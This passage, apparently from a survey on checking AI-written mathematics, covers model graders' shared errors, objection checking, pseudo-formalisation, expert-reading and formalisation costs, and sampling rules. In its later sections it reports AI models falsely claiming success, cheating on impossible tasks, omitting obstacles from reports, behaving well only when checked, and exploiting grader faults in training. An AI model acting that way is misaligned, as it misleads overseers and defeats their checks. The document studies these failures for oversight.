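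Style can also sway a grader. In *QEDBENCH*, two of the seven graders gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, although GPT-5.2 Pro didn't. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a simple rule based partly on style could grade a benchmark's proofs more accurately than GPT-4.1. The rule marked a proof correct if it contained a row of dashes and the problem didn't mention a triangle, and it was right 65% of the time. It worked because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tended to separate sections with dashes, and because models often got geometry wrong.

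When a proof's style is a clue to whether it is correct, it is hard to tell whether a grader has learned any mathematics. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B on expert verdicts raised the share of its accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. On problems with a numerical answer, where style was no guide, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer barely changed. The researchers suspect that the model had mostly learned to notice signs of a badly written proof.

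Model graders also mark down valid proofs that are written in an unexpected way. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute this to the experts accepting proofs that left out routine steps, while the models required those steps to be written down. They suggest that the models also marked down correct algorithms that differed from the usual templates.

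Graders can excuse omissions that matter, and they can also penalize a proof for leaving out steps it doesn't need. Telling them to be stricter helps with the first problem but makes the second worse.

### Errors that graders share

If graders made mistakes independently, an overseer could get a very low false acceptance rate by requiring several of them to agree. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, provides a good test of this. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 expert-marked solutions to 30 olympiad problems, with a reference solution for each problem. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass. These rates follow from the reported results:

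| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of the three | 16% | 9% |
| All three must pass the proof | 7% | 22% |

Requiring all three graders to agree reduces false acceptances, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. In that case, all three would accept a wrong proof only about 0.5% of the time (28% × 18% × 10%), or about three of the 659 failed solutions. In fact, all three accepted about 45. This is partly because some wrong proofs are nearly right, which makes them hard for every grader to judge, and the experts may have been too harsh on a few.

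Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied the same problem in model judges generally. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which sounds low. But a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. For ten judges this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a vote.

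A grader can also share errors with the model that wrote the proof. DeepSeek's researchers found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate grader could easily find the flaws. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no sign that graders favoured proofs by models from the same family, but comparing families wouldn't reveal a kind of gap that models from every company tend to overlook.

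Adding more graders also makes it more likely that a correct proof will be rejected when the harshest verdict counts. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs and its errors are independent between readings, taking the harshest of eight readings will reject about 34% of them (1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>). Catching a false objection then requires something other than a vote.

### Checking the grader's objections

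*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that writes and grades proofs. The grader gets no reference solution. It lists the problems it finds in a proof and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

The developers first trained the grader to match scores from mathematicians. But the grader could get full credit for failing a bad proof even if the errors it described didn't exist. So they trained a second model to read the grader's report and judge whether the errors were real and justified the score. They then rewarded the grader for reports the second model rated highly.

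The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model gave those ratings, and the grader had been trained to get high ratings from it, so a mathematician might see less improvement. In the finished system, one model serves as both the grader and the second model, which makes shared errors more likely.

Checking objections makes it possible to use many readings without rejecting every proof that gets one bad review:

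1. The grader writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. If a report describes an error, the model checks that report several times, and the objection stands if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no objection stands, the proof passes. The developers discard any remaining doubtful cases or send them to experts.

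This works because checking whether a particular objection is right is easier than finding an error in a long proof. Shao and colleagues used the process to label new training examples, and in the last two rounds it replaced human labelling altogether. In spot checks, its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

For difficult competition problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 readings or it ran out of attempts. Experts then marked the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The problems it fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 readings. This is encouraging, but the experts marked proofs for a few dozen problems at most, and the developers had trained the proof writer to satisfy the grader.

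### Rewriting a proof into small steps

A long proof is hard to grade because a step on the last page may depend on a condition from the first. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow a feature of formal proofs to deal with this. They have a model rewrite the proof as a series of modules, still in ordinary mathematical language. Each module states what it assumes, what it concludes and why the conclusion follows. The method, pseudo-formalisation, has four steps:

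1. A model rewrites the proof as modules. It can also compare the result with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately, taking the conclusions of the earlier modules it uses as given.
3. The model collects the objections and decides which ones matter, depending on how strict the user wants it to be. A typo might count before publication but not otherwise.
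4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In the IMO solution with the sign error, the module for the later claim states exactly what the earlier result established, namely that the set can't contain both a number and its negative. The grader can compare the claim with that result directly, and it found the error.

The researchers compared pseudo-formalisation with having the same model grade the original proof in one go. The first test used 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, in which people had marked every wrong step. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalisation wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

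The second test used 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors had later announced a correction, with 109 known errors in total. Pseudo-formalisation found more of these errors and raised fewer false alarms, but even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that didn't match the known ones. Some of those may be real, because the authors might have missed other mistakes or corrected them without saying so.

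The third test avoided that uncertainty by using detailed referee reports on AI-written solutions to research problems from a project called First Proof. The researchers kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, 13 of them flawed, with 24 errors between them. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, and counted an error as found only if the grader also gave the right reason:

| Method | Errors found in one run | Share of objections that were right |
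|---|---|---|
| Grading the original proof | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-formalisation | 66% | 77% |

The difference is about three errors out of 24. More runs raised the share of errors found by pseudo-formalisation to 71%, but barely changed the share found by the other method.

Simply grading a proof one step at a time doesn't work as well. When Mahdavi and colleagues tried it, the grader rejected too many correct proofs. Barkallah and colleagues also got worse results when they graded the original steps separately. A sentence in an ordinary proof seldom states everything it relies on, so a grader that is given only that sentence, or has to search the rest of the proof for its assumptions, is at a disadvantage.

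Rewriting a proof as modules can introduce mistakes. A model that tends to fill in missing steps might repair a flawed proof while translating it, and the grader would then pass an argument that the author never made. Comparing the modules with the original should catch many such changes, but a model does that comparison too. An overseer could avoid the translation by asking the proof writer to produce modules from the start.

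### Grading without a reference solution

Competition problems usually have a written correct solution that can serve as a reference. Results that depend on such a reference may not carry over to open research problems, which have no known solution.

How much a reference helps varies between studies. In the experiments by Ospanov and colleagues, a reference and a marking scheme raised models' quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) by 0.06 on average. Some smaller models did worse, because they couldn't follow the reference and made things up. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a reference was of little benefit for judging proofs.

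Two other studies suggest that a reference helps cheaper graders catch up with expensive ones. Naik and colleagues found that, without a reference, small models were up to about 10 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. Accuracy, measured as the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. Grayzel found no clear difference between GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.7 when they had a reference. On a sample of 200 solutions, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass or fail decision 85.1% of the time, averaged over four runs, and Opus did so 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B cost about $0.0016 per proof and Opus about $0.16. Grayzel suggests that the reference leaves the grader less to do.

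The baseline for these percentages is 71.5%, the rate at which a grader that failed every solution in the sample would have agreed with the experts. In the full test, the experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three cheap graders passed, even though the graders had a reference.

Research problems are also harder, so a larger share of the attempts will be wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a difficult problem and 20 are correct. A grader that accepts 15% of wrong proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones will pass 18 correct proofs and 147 wrong ones, so only 11% of the proofs that pass will be correct. The grader still narrows the search, since it removes 835 attempts, only two of them correct. Someone then has to formalise the remaining 165 or have an expert read them.

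## Deciding where to spend expert time

An overseer can usually buy more computing time to grade or formalise proofs. Experts are harder to get, since only a few people may know a field well enough to judge a new proof in it. It makes sense to run the automated checks first and save the experts for what those checks miss.

### What expert reading has taken

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> such pairs, for some fixed ε greater than 0. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof and comments from all nine authors.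 In its worked example, ε is about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

How long the check took depended on who did it. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory in it, and he wrote that it didn't take him long to be convinced. W. T. Gowers, a leading figure in combinatorics, said he lacked the background for a detailed assessment. Victor Wang thought that the check went smoothly partly because the argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to go through a longer one. None of the nine said how many hours they spent. Experts also have to spend time on failed proofs, and Melanie Matchett Wood said that a success like this doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

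First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, gives a better idea of how much expert time it takes to check proofs. It tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) announced the first round in February. Anyone could try the ten problems, and the organizers had no formal grading scheme. They found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS).

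*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter second round. The organizers ran four systems on ten new problems and got 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Thirty experts graded them, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions. If all 30 referees worked two eight-hour days, they spent a combined 480 hours, or about 12 per solution.

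Even after that much reading, referees don't always agree. Barkallah and colleagues tested graders on the 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, out of 29 or 30 from three of the four systems.

The referees often found that solutions covered routine parts in great detail and the hardest steps only briefly. Some called a key claim "standard", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. This makes AI proofs slow to read, because readers have to check even the parts that look carefully written. Terence Tao says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that you could once recognize a bad mathematician by bad writing and misplaced emphasis, but that AI has "broken that signal".

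The third round, in October 2026, gave systems a reason not to waste the referees' time. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a problem that a system declined counted as zero, so a bad proof could cost more than none. These were the results on ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026):

| System | Judged correct | Declined |
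|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | None reported |
| MerLean | 4 | None reported |
| Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Humanize, an open-weight system | 0 | None reported |

Siege had three of its five submissions accepted and declined to submit five others, which left the referees less to check. Declining helps when a system can tell which of its proofs are likely to fail, but it is not better in itself, since GPT-6 Astra solved more problems than Siege.

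Google DeepMind worked at a larger scale, screening 700 of Erdős's problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. A model first went through the candidate answers in ordinary language, and human experts evaluated what remained. In the end, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the researchers counted 13 problems as addressed:

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Listed as open and screened | 700 |
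| Addressed after expert evaluation | 13 |
| Already solved in the literature | 8 |
| Solved by the AI system in an apparently new way | 5 |

Fewer than 1 in 50 problems got through, and most of those turned out to have published solutions. The experts therefore needed to know both the literature and how to judge a proof.

Reading can now cost more than finding the proofs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the price of the tokens needed to find all ten at roughly $2,000. The document runs to nearly 250 pages. First Proof's referees spent at least an hour per page between them, and at that rate the ten proofs would take 250 hours or more. Unless the experts worked for less than $8 an hour, reading would cost more than the search did. (The $2,000 doesn't include the cost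 of training the model.)

An expert who already knows the problem may be much faster. One of the ten results concerns games in which two players share a quantum state and answer questions without communicating. If they can't be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning many games played at once falls exponentially with the number of games. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he guessed that checking all the calculations might take him an afternoon. He complained that the paper presenting the result explained the boilerplate at length but introduced the crucial step deep in the text, as if it were obvious.

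Readers can also find slips in the written version of a proof. In August 2026, a note corrected a reversed condition in one of OpenAI's published proofs. A formal proof doesn't rule out such slips in the manuscript, because the kernel checks only the formal version.

### How fast formalisation became cheaper

Until 2026, formalising a proof instead of having an expert read it took far too much work for most research mathematics. In his Xena Project blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard describes how quickly that changed.

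The difficulty with the Erdős counterexample was that it relies on a theorem whose proof takes more than 100 pages and large parts of global class field theory, a branch of number theory from the early twentieth century that has no short proofs. In 2025, Buzzard helped run a summer school on formalising class field theory, and the global half seemed "like a fantasy". A year later, his group had nearly finished the "local" half.

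| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI announces the counterexample, with no formal proof |
| 26 May | Buzzard hears that a company, Logical Intelligence, has formalised the argument, but its proof takes the hard theorem as an assumption |
| 26 June | Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announces a complete formal proof, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote under his direction |
| 11 July | Claude Fable formalises a different counterexample, from a 12-page document, in four hours |

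Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks. Mathlib, which people wrote and reviewed over nine years, has 2.3 million. Sol therefore wrote about 80 times as many lines per week, but Buzzard found some of Sol's code horrible, and Mathlib's contributors write theirs for other people to reuse.

The July counterexample settled a question in algebraic geometry that Alexander Grothendieck had asked 60 years earlier. When a colleague sent Buzzard the model's 12-page argument, he refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file. He confirmed that it contained only theorems and no harmful code, that the statement used only Mathlib's definitions, and that Lean accepted the proof. The last two checks together took him less than five minutes. By First Proof's standard, reading the 12 pages might have taken several experts a combined day or more.

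Formalisation can also catch mistakes that an expert has missed. Buzzard had two models write an exposition of a theory he needed and looked through it himself. He then passed it to Logos, which was developing a formalisation tool. A day later, the people at Logos correctly told him that one of the claims was false and that they had an explicit counterexample.

John D. Cook tried to put a number on the change. In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week of 40 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, guessed that a page of research takes 20 times as long. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations has 166 pages, so by this reckoning it would have needed

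166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours

of human work. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it in 17 hours. Cook concluded that the cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 10,000, but he was comparing hours of paid work with hours on the clock. OpenAI didn't publish the cost of those 17 hours. A commenter on Cook's post put it at one or two million dollars without giving a source, which would make the saving much smaller.

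Finding that proof was expensive too. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they tried that week. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. After such an expensive search, even an expensive formalisation could be worth paying for.

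Formalising a proof isn't always quicker than having an expert read it. Mathematicians had accepted the Erdős counterexample by the day OpenAI announced it, and the complete formal proof came five weeks later. Reading is quicker when the argument is short, the right expert is available, and the proof depends on a large theory that nobody has formalised in Lean. Once someone has formalised the theory, later proofs can use it, so formalising may be the quicker choice a few months later.

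### What a formal proof leaves to the experts

As with the Riemann hypothesis, a formal proof can settle that a statement is true before anyone understands why. Yuen assumed that OpenAI's theorem was correct, partly because it came with a Lean proof, but wrote that this gave him no understanding. He wanted to know why anybody would have tried this approach and what else it could prove. Other researchers have since begun to find out. Song soon proved a much stronger bound, and Jain then found a different proof of it (Jain, 2026, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*). For the Erdős counterexample, too, the experts' main contribution was a simpler and more general argument. The model's version needed several primes with a special property, and Will Sawin noticed that one was enough.

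Lean also can't check whether a result has already been proved outside its libraries. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős problem 397, one of the problems GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved in January 2026, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result therefore wasn't new, though the formal proof was still valid.

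A kernel also doesn't check whether a proof credits earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of OpenAI's ten results drew complaints within days. Stephen Miller said that the result on packing spheres in high dimensions depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and that OpenAI's document presented the argument as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio found that the key step in a result about groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with attribution in the paper, but he criticized OpenAI's publicity for claiming that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. OpenAI later corrected that wording.

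First Proof's referees had seen the same thing. Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line, down to his terms and the letters he used as labels, without citing him. Some of the systems that made these mistakes had a step for checking citations. Such a step can confirm that the references in a proof are real, but it may not detect a missing one. To find missing citations, the overseer needs somebody who knows the field, or at least a separate search of the literature.

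### What each check costs

This table puts the prices side by side. The expert-reading times follow from total hours and numbers of proofs, so they are rough averages.

| Check | Money | Computing time | A person's time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one reference | Up to about $0.01 | About 2 seconds with a rule-based program | No figure for settling a flag | Kim and colleagues |
| Checking one claim against sources | $0.21 to $1.16 | About 5 seconds with a simpler checker | 10 minutes without a checker | Huang and colleagues; Sadeghi and Khajavi; Hirsch and colleagues |
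| One model grading of a proof | $0.0016 to $0.16 | No figure | None | Grayzel |
| Expert reading of a university-level proof | No figure | None | About 45 minutes | Gonzalez and colleagues |
| Expert reading of a research proof | No figure | None | About 12 hours, shared by two or three referees | Abouzaid and colleagues |
| Formalising a research proof | No figure | 4 hours to 3 weeks | No figure for directing the model | Xena Project; OpenAI |
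| Replaying a formal proof in a kernel | No figure | Under 5 minutes for 1,076 lines; 28 minutes on 80 processor threads for 17 million | A few minutes or more to read the statement | Xena Project; Sutherland's log |

The biggest gap in the evidence is the price of formalisation. The companies that do most of it use their own models and don't publish what they spend, so an outside overseer can't yet compare the cost with an expert's fee. Nobody reports how many formalisation attempts fail, either, and the successes are probably the easier cases.

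People rarely run model grading just once, so it can cost much more than the table's price for a single grading. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) takes 15 votes for each decision. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a model writes 128 proofs of a problem and then grades each different proof 64 times, for up to 8,192 gradings in the first of up to eight rounds. That many gradings would cost about $13 per problem at the lower price in the table and about $1,300 at the higher price, which could pay for a good deal of an expert's time.

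### When a check is worth its price

An overseer can decide whether to check an item with a simple rule. The check is worth running if

*p* × *c* × *H* > cost of the check

Here *p* is the chance that the item is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *H* is the harm the error would do if it got through.

Suppose that 5% of a report's citations don't support their claims, that a careful reader would catch 90% of these, and that checking each citation takes ten minutes of the reader's time, which costs $10. Each check then prevents, on average, 4.5% of the harm a bad citation would do (0.05 × 0.9), so it is worth the cost if that harm would exceed about $222. This threshold probably excludes most background references and includes any citation that supports a drug dose. An automated check that costs $0.21 and catches 70% of the errors would be worth running if the harm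 would exceed $6.

Running the automated check first lowers the share of wrong citations among those that reach the reader. If the check also rejects 10% of the good citations, that share falls from 5% to about 1.7%. The reader's ten minutes are then worth spending only if an error would do more than about $640 of harm. This assumes the reader would catch the same share of the remaining errors, which is optimistic because the program has probably caught the easy ones.

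The same reasoning applies to proofs. In the earlier example, a grader passes 165 of 1,000 attempts. At 12 hours per attempt, reading all 1,000 would take 12,000 hours and find 20 correct proofs, or 600 hours per correct proof. Reading only the 165 would take 1,980 hours and find 18 of them, or 110 hours per correct proof. Formalising the 165 first could save most of those 1,980 hours, since few of the wrong proofs could be formalised, though a failed formalisation doesn't prove that the argument was wrong.

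The rule leaves out false alarms. If a check often rejects good items, the time people spend on those items should be counted as part of the time the check takes. The rule also applies to only one kind of error at a time. A kernel catches nearly every invalid step in a formal proof, so *c* is close to 1 for that kind of error. But it never catches a missing acknowledgement of earlier work, so *c* is 0 and the kernel is no help there, however little time it takes to run. After a proof has passed a kernel, an expert's time is therefore better spent on the formal statement and the earlier literature than on rereading the steps.

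Many overseers have a fixed number of expert hours rather than a budget in dollars. They can divide *p* × *c* × *H* by the hours each check would take, start with the check that scores highest, and continue until the hours run out. For this, they need only a rough ranking of the harms, not a price for each. For example, they should check a lemma that forty later results depend on before one that nobody uses.

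### How many items to sample

The hardest number to get is usually *p*. For citations, an overseer can estimate it by checking a random sample.

If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, that has to be 5% or less, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of faulty items | Sample needed | Time at 10 minutes each |
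|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

If a fraction *p* of the items are faulty, a random sample of about 3 ÷ *p* items has a 95% chance of including at least one fault. The sample can be smaller for a short list because it covers a large part of the list. If 5 of 100 citations are wrong, for example, checking 45 is enough. A checker who misses some faults needs a larger sample. Someone who notices only 60% of them has to treat a 5% fault rate as if it were 3%, and on a long list needs to check 99 items instead of 59.

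Finding no faulty citations in a sample of 59 is good evidence that fewer than 5% of the report's citations are faulty. A report with 1,000 citations could still have dozens of faulty ones outside the sample. The overseer has to choose the sample at random after receiving the report. If the first 59 citations are all to famous papers, checking only those would make the report look much more reliable than it is.

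Sampling works for citations because they are mostly separate. A wrong one damages the claim it supports and leaves the others alone, so a report in which 1% of the citations are bad may still be useful. (If the main conclusion depends on one source, the overseer should check that source in any case.)

Random sampling works less well for proofs, because a proof's conclusion can depend on every step. If one step in a 300-step proof is wrong, the fault rate is only a third of a percent, but the proof fails. A random sample of 59 steps has about a 20% chance of including the wrong step. A 95% chance requires reading 285 steps, so a reader who wants that much assurance might as well read all 300.

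Errors in proofs are also unevenly spread. First Proof's referees found that AI solutions were weakest at the hardest steps. Those steps make up a small part of the text, so a random sample would be mostly routine algebra. A reader with only an hour should find the hardest steps and check them first. This can show that a proof is wrong, but not that it is right.

An overseer with thousands of separate proofs can still estimate how many are wrong by sampling them, as long as someone reads each sampled proof in full.

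### Whether step-by-step checking repays its cost

Some systems have models check every step of an answer and decline to answer if a step fails. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefits and drawbacks of one such system. One model answers a question, and another rewrites the answer as a series of steps, each with a justification. Further models judge the steps, and the system tries to repair any that fail. It then either certifies the answer or declines to answer.

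The researchers used small open-weight models on three sets of questions. GPQA has difficult science questions, AIME has problems from a mathematics competition for school students, and MATH-500 has easier mathematics problems.

| Questions | First answers that were right | Attempts certified | Certified answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
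| MATH-500 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

Whether certification is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. On 100 GPQA questions, the model would get about 56 right and 44 wrong on the first try. After certification, about 31 right answers and 4 wrong ones remain, so the user gives up roughly 26 right answers to avoid 39 wrong ones. Ignoring computing costs, that is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good. On MATH-500, the user gives up about 11 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to do nearly six times as much harm as a right one does good.

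Checking a GPQA question took an average of 44,761 output tokens, about eight and a half times as many as answering it. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried using those tokens to generate eight separate answers, keeping only the questions on which enough of them agreed. At 35% coverage, voting got 82.9% right and certification got 87.6%, but with only 100 questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. Voting with thirty answers did better than certification, getting 92.7% right at 41% coverage, but used 1.57 times as many tokens in total.

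Unlike voting, certification produces a list of steps that a person can inspect. But the steps were less reliable than the answers. Other language models, which didn't have the answer key, accepted only 61% to 68% of the certified arguments. In 25 of the 105 certified cases, the answer matched the key but the model that audited every case rejected the argument. No person or kernel checked whether the rejections were correct, so they are a reason for caution rather than a measured error rate.

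The system sometimes certified an answer only after adding an assumption, such as a choice of units. Of the 54 answers it certified without an added assumption, 52 were right, compared with 40 of the 51 that needed one. An overseer with enough expert time to review half of the answers would do better to start with those that needed an added assumption.

Declined answers also need sorting into those a judge rejected and those no judge saw. In a separate run of 100 questions, 88 finished, and in 52 of those the system failed to write a valid list of steps, so the argument never reached a judge. An expert who mistook these for rejected answers would look for errors that nobody had identified.

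## Judging what a passed check says about the model

An overseer who has checked a model's work may conclude that the output is right, that the model is usually right on similar tasks, or that the model is trustworthy on other kinds of work. It helps to keep these conclusions separate.

### From one output to the model

| Check | What a pass shows about this output | What the overseer also needs, to conclude that the model is usually right |
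|---|---|---|
| Search for the cited work | The work exists | Results for a random sample of the model's references |
| Support check | The claim is true if the source is right | Results for a random sample of its citations |
| Kernel, with a reviewed statement | The theorem is true, barring a kernel fault | The number of failed attempts |
| Model grader | The proof may be right, depending on the grader's error rates and how many wrong proofs it receives | The number of failed attempts and the grader's error rates |

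A model that proves a theorem on its thousandth attempt has produced a correct proof, but its success rate is 0.1%.

None of these checks does much to show that the model is trustworthy elsewhere. Suppose a careful model passes each check 99% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. Fifty passes are about 117 times as likely from the careful model (0.99<sup>50</sup> ÷ 0.9<sup>50</sup>), which is strong evidence that the model isn't careless. But a model that is careful only when it expects a check would also pass 99% of the time, so no number of passes would distinguish it from the careful one. Yudkowsky's provability oracle is the extreme case, since its proofs can be valid even if the AI is hostile.

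Developers have the same difficulty with their own safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's findings that the two later models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

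Passed checks on tasks a model can do are also weak evidence of how it behaves on tasks it can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

A failed check can be more informative than a passed one. If a model cites a work that doesn't exist, or submits a proof that exploits a fault in the proof checker's kernel, the overseer has a reason to look harder at everything else the model produced.

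### Many attempts at the same check

If a grader accepts 5% of wrong proofs and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 wrong proofs passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. To keep that chance down to 5%, the grader would have to accept only about 0.1% of wrong proofs.

But if the grader always overlooks one kind of gap, it may pass all of 50 proofs with that gap, even if it would fail all of 50 with other faults. The number of attempts then matters less than whether the model ever writes a proof with that gap.

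An overseer who sees only the proof that passed can't tell how many others failed, so it helps to ask for the number of attempts and to check the final proof again with a method that wasn't used to select it. The same applies when a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score.

### Training a model to pass

Training has a stronger effect than selection, because it makes the model more likely to produce whatever passed before. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a question several times, a checker scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes answers like those that scored 1 more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes, and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often the checker makes one.

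If the mistakes are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a *J* of 0.7, so the model should learn at about 70% of the normal speed. If *J* is 0, the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and if it is below 0, they favour wrong answers.

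Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the questions, which gives a *J* of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when all the scores were correct. But *J* doesn't fully predict the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed only 30% of the scores, and false acceptances do more damage than false rejections at the same *J*.

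A checker's mistakes are much more harmful when the model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The model trained with it got 0.6% of the questions right, compared with 85.6% when trained with a sound checker. When the grader is itself a model, the model in training can also learn to make it accept empty answers.

One way to reduce false acceptances is to retrain the grader on its known faults. In one experiment, this prevented every collapse that false acceptances had caused. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained graders wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

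A grader's error rates also change as the model it grades improves. One grader, working without reference answers, caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and fairly small models, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

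Kernels are much harder than graders for a model to exploit during training, because their faults are rare and developers can fix them once found. In one reviewed study, a model's most common answer to a question earned a reward only if a Lean proof backed it. Three models trained this way did about as well on average as models trained with an answer key. The formal statement is then the weak point, because a model that writes its own statements could earn rewards by choosing ones that are easier to prove.

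### Solutions that people can follow

Training a model only to get right answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model this way on school mathematics problems. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

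The researchers then tried to train for answers that were both right and easy to check, using a small model as the verifier and a larger one as the prover. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.

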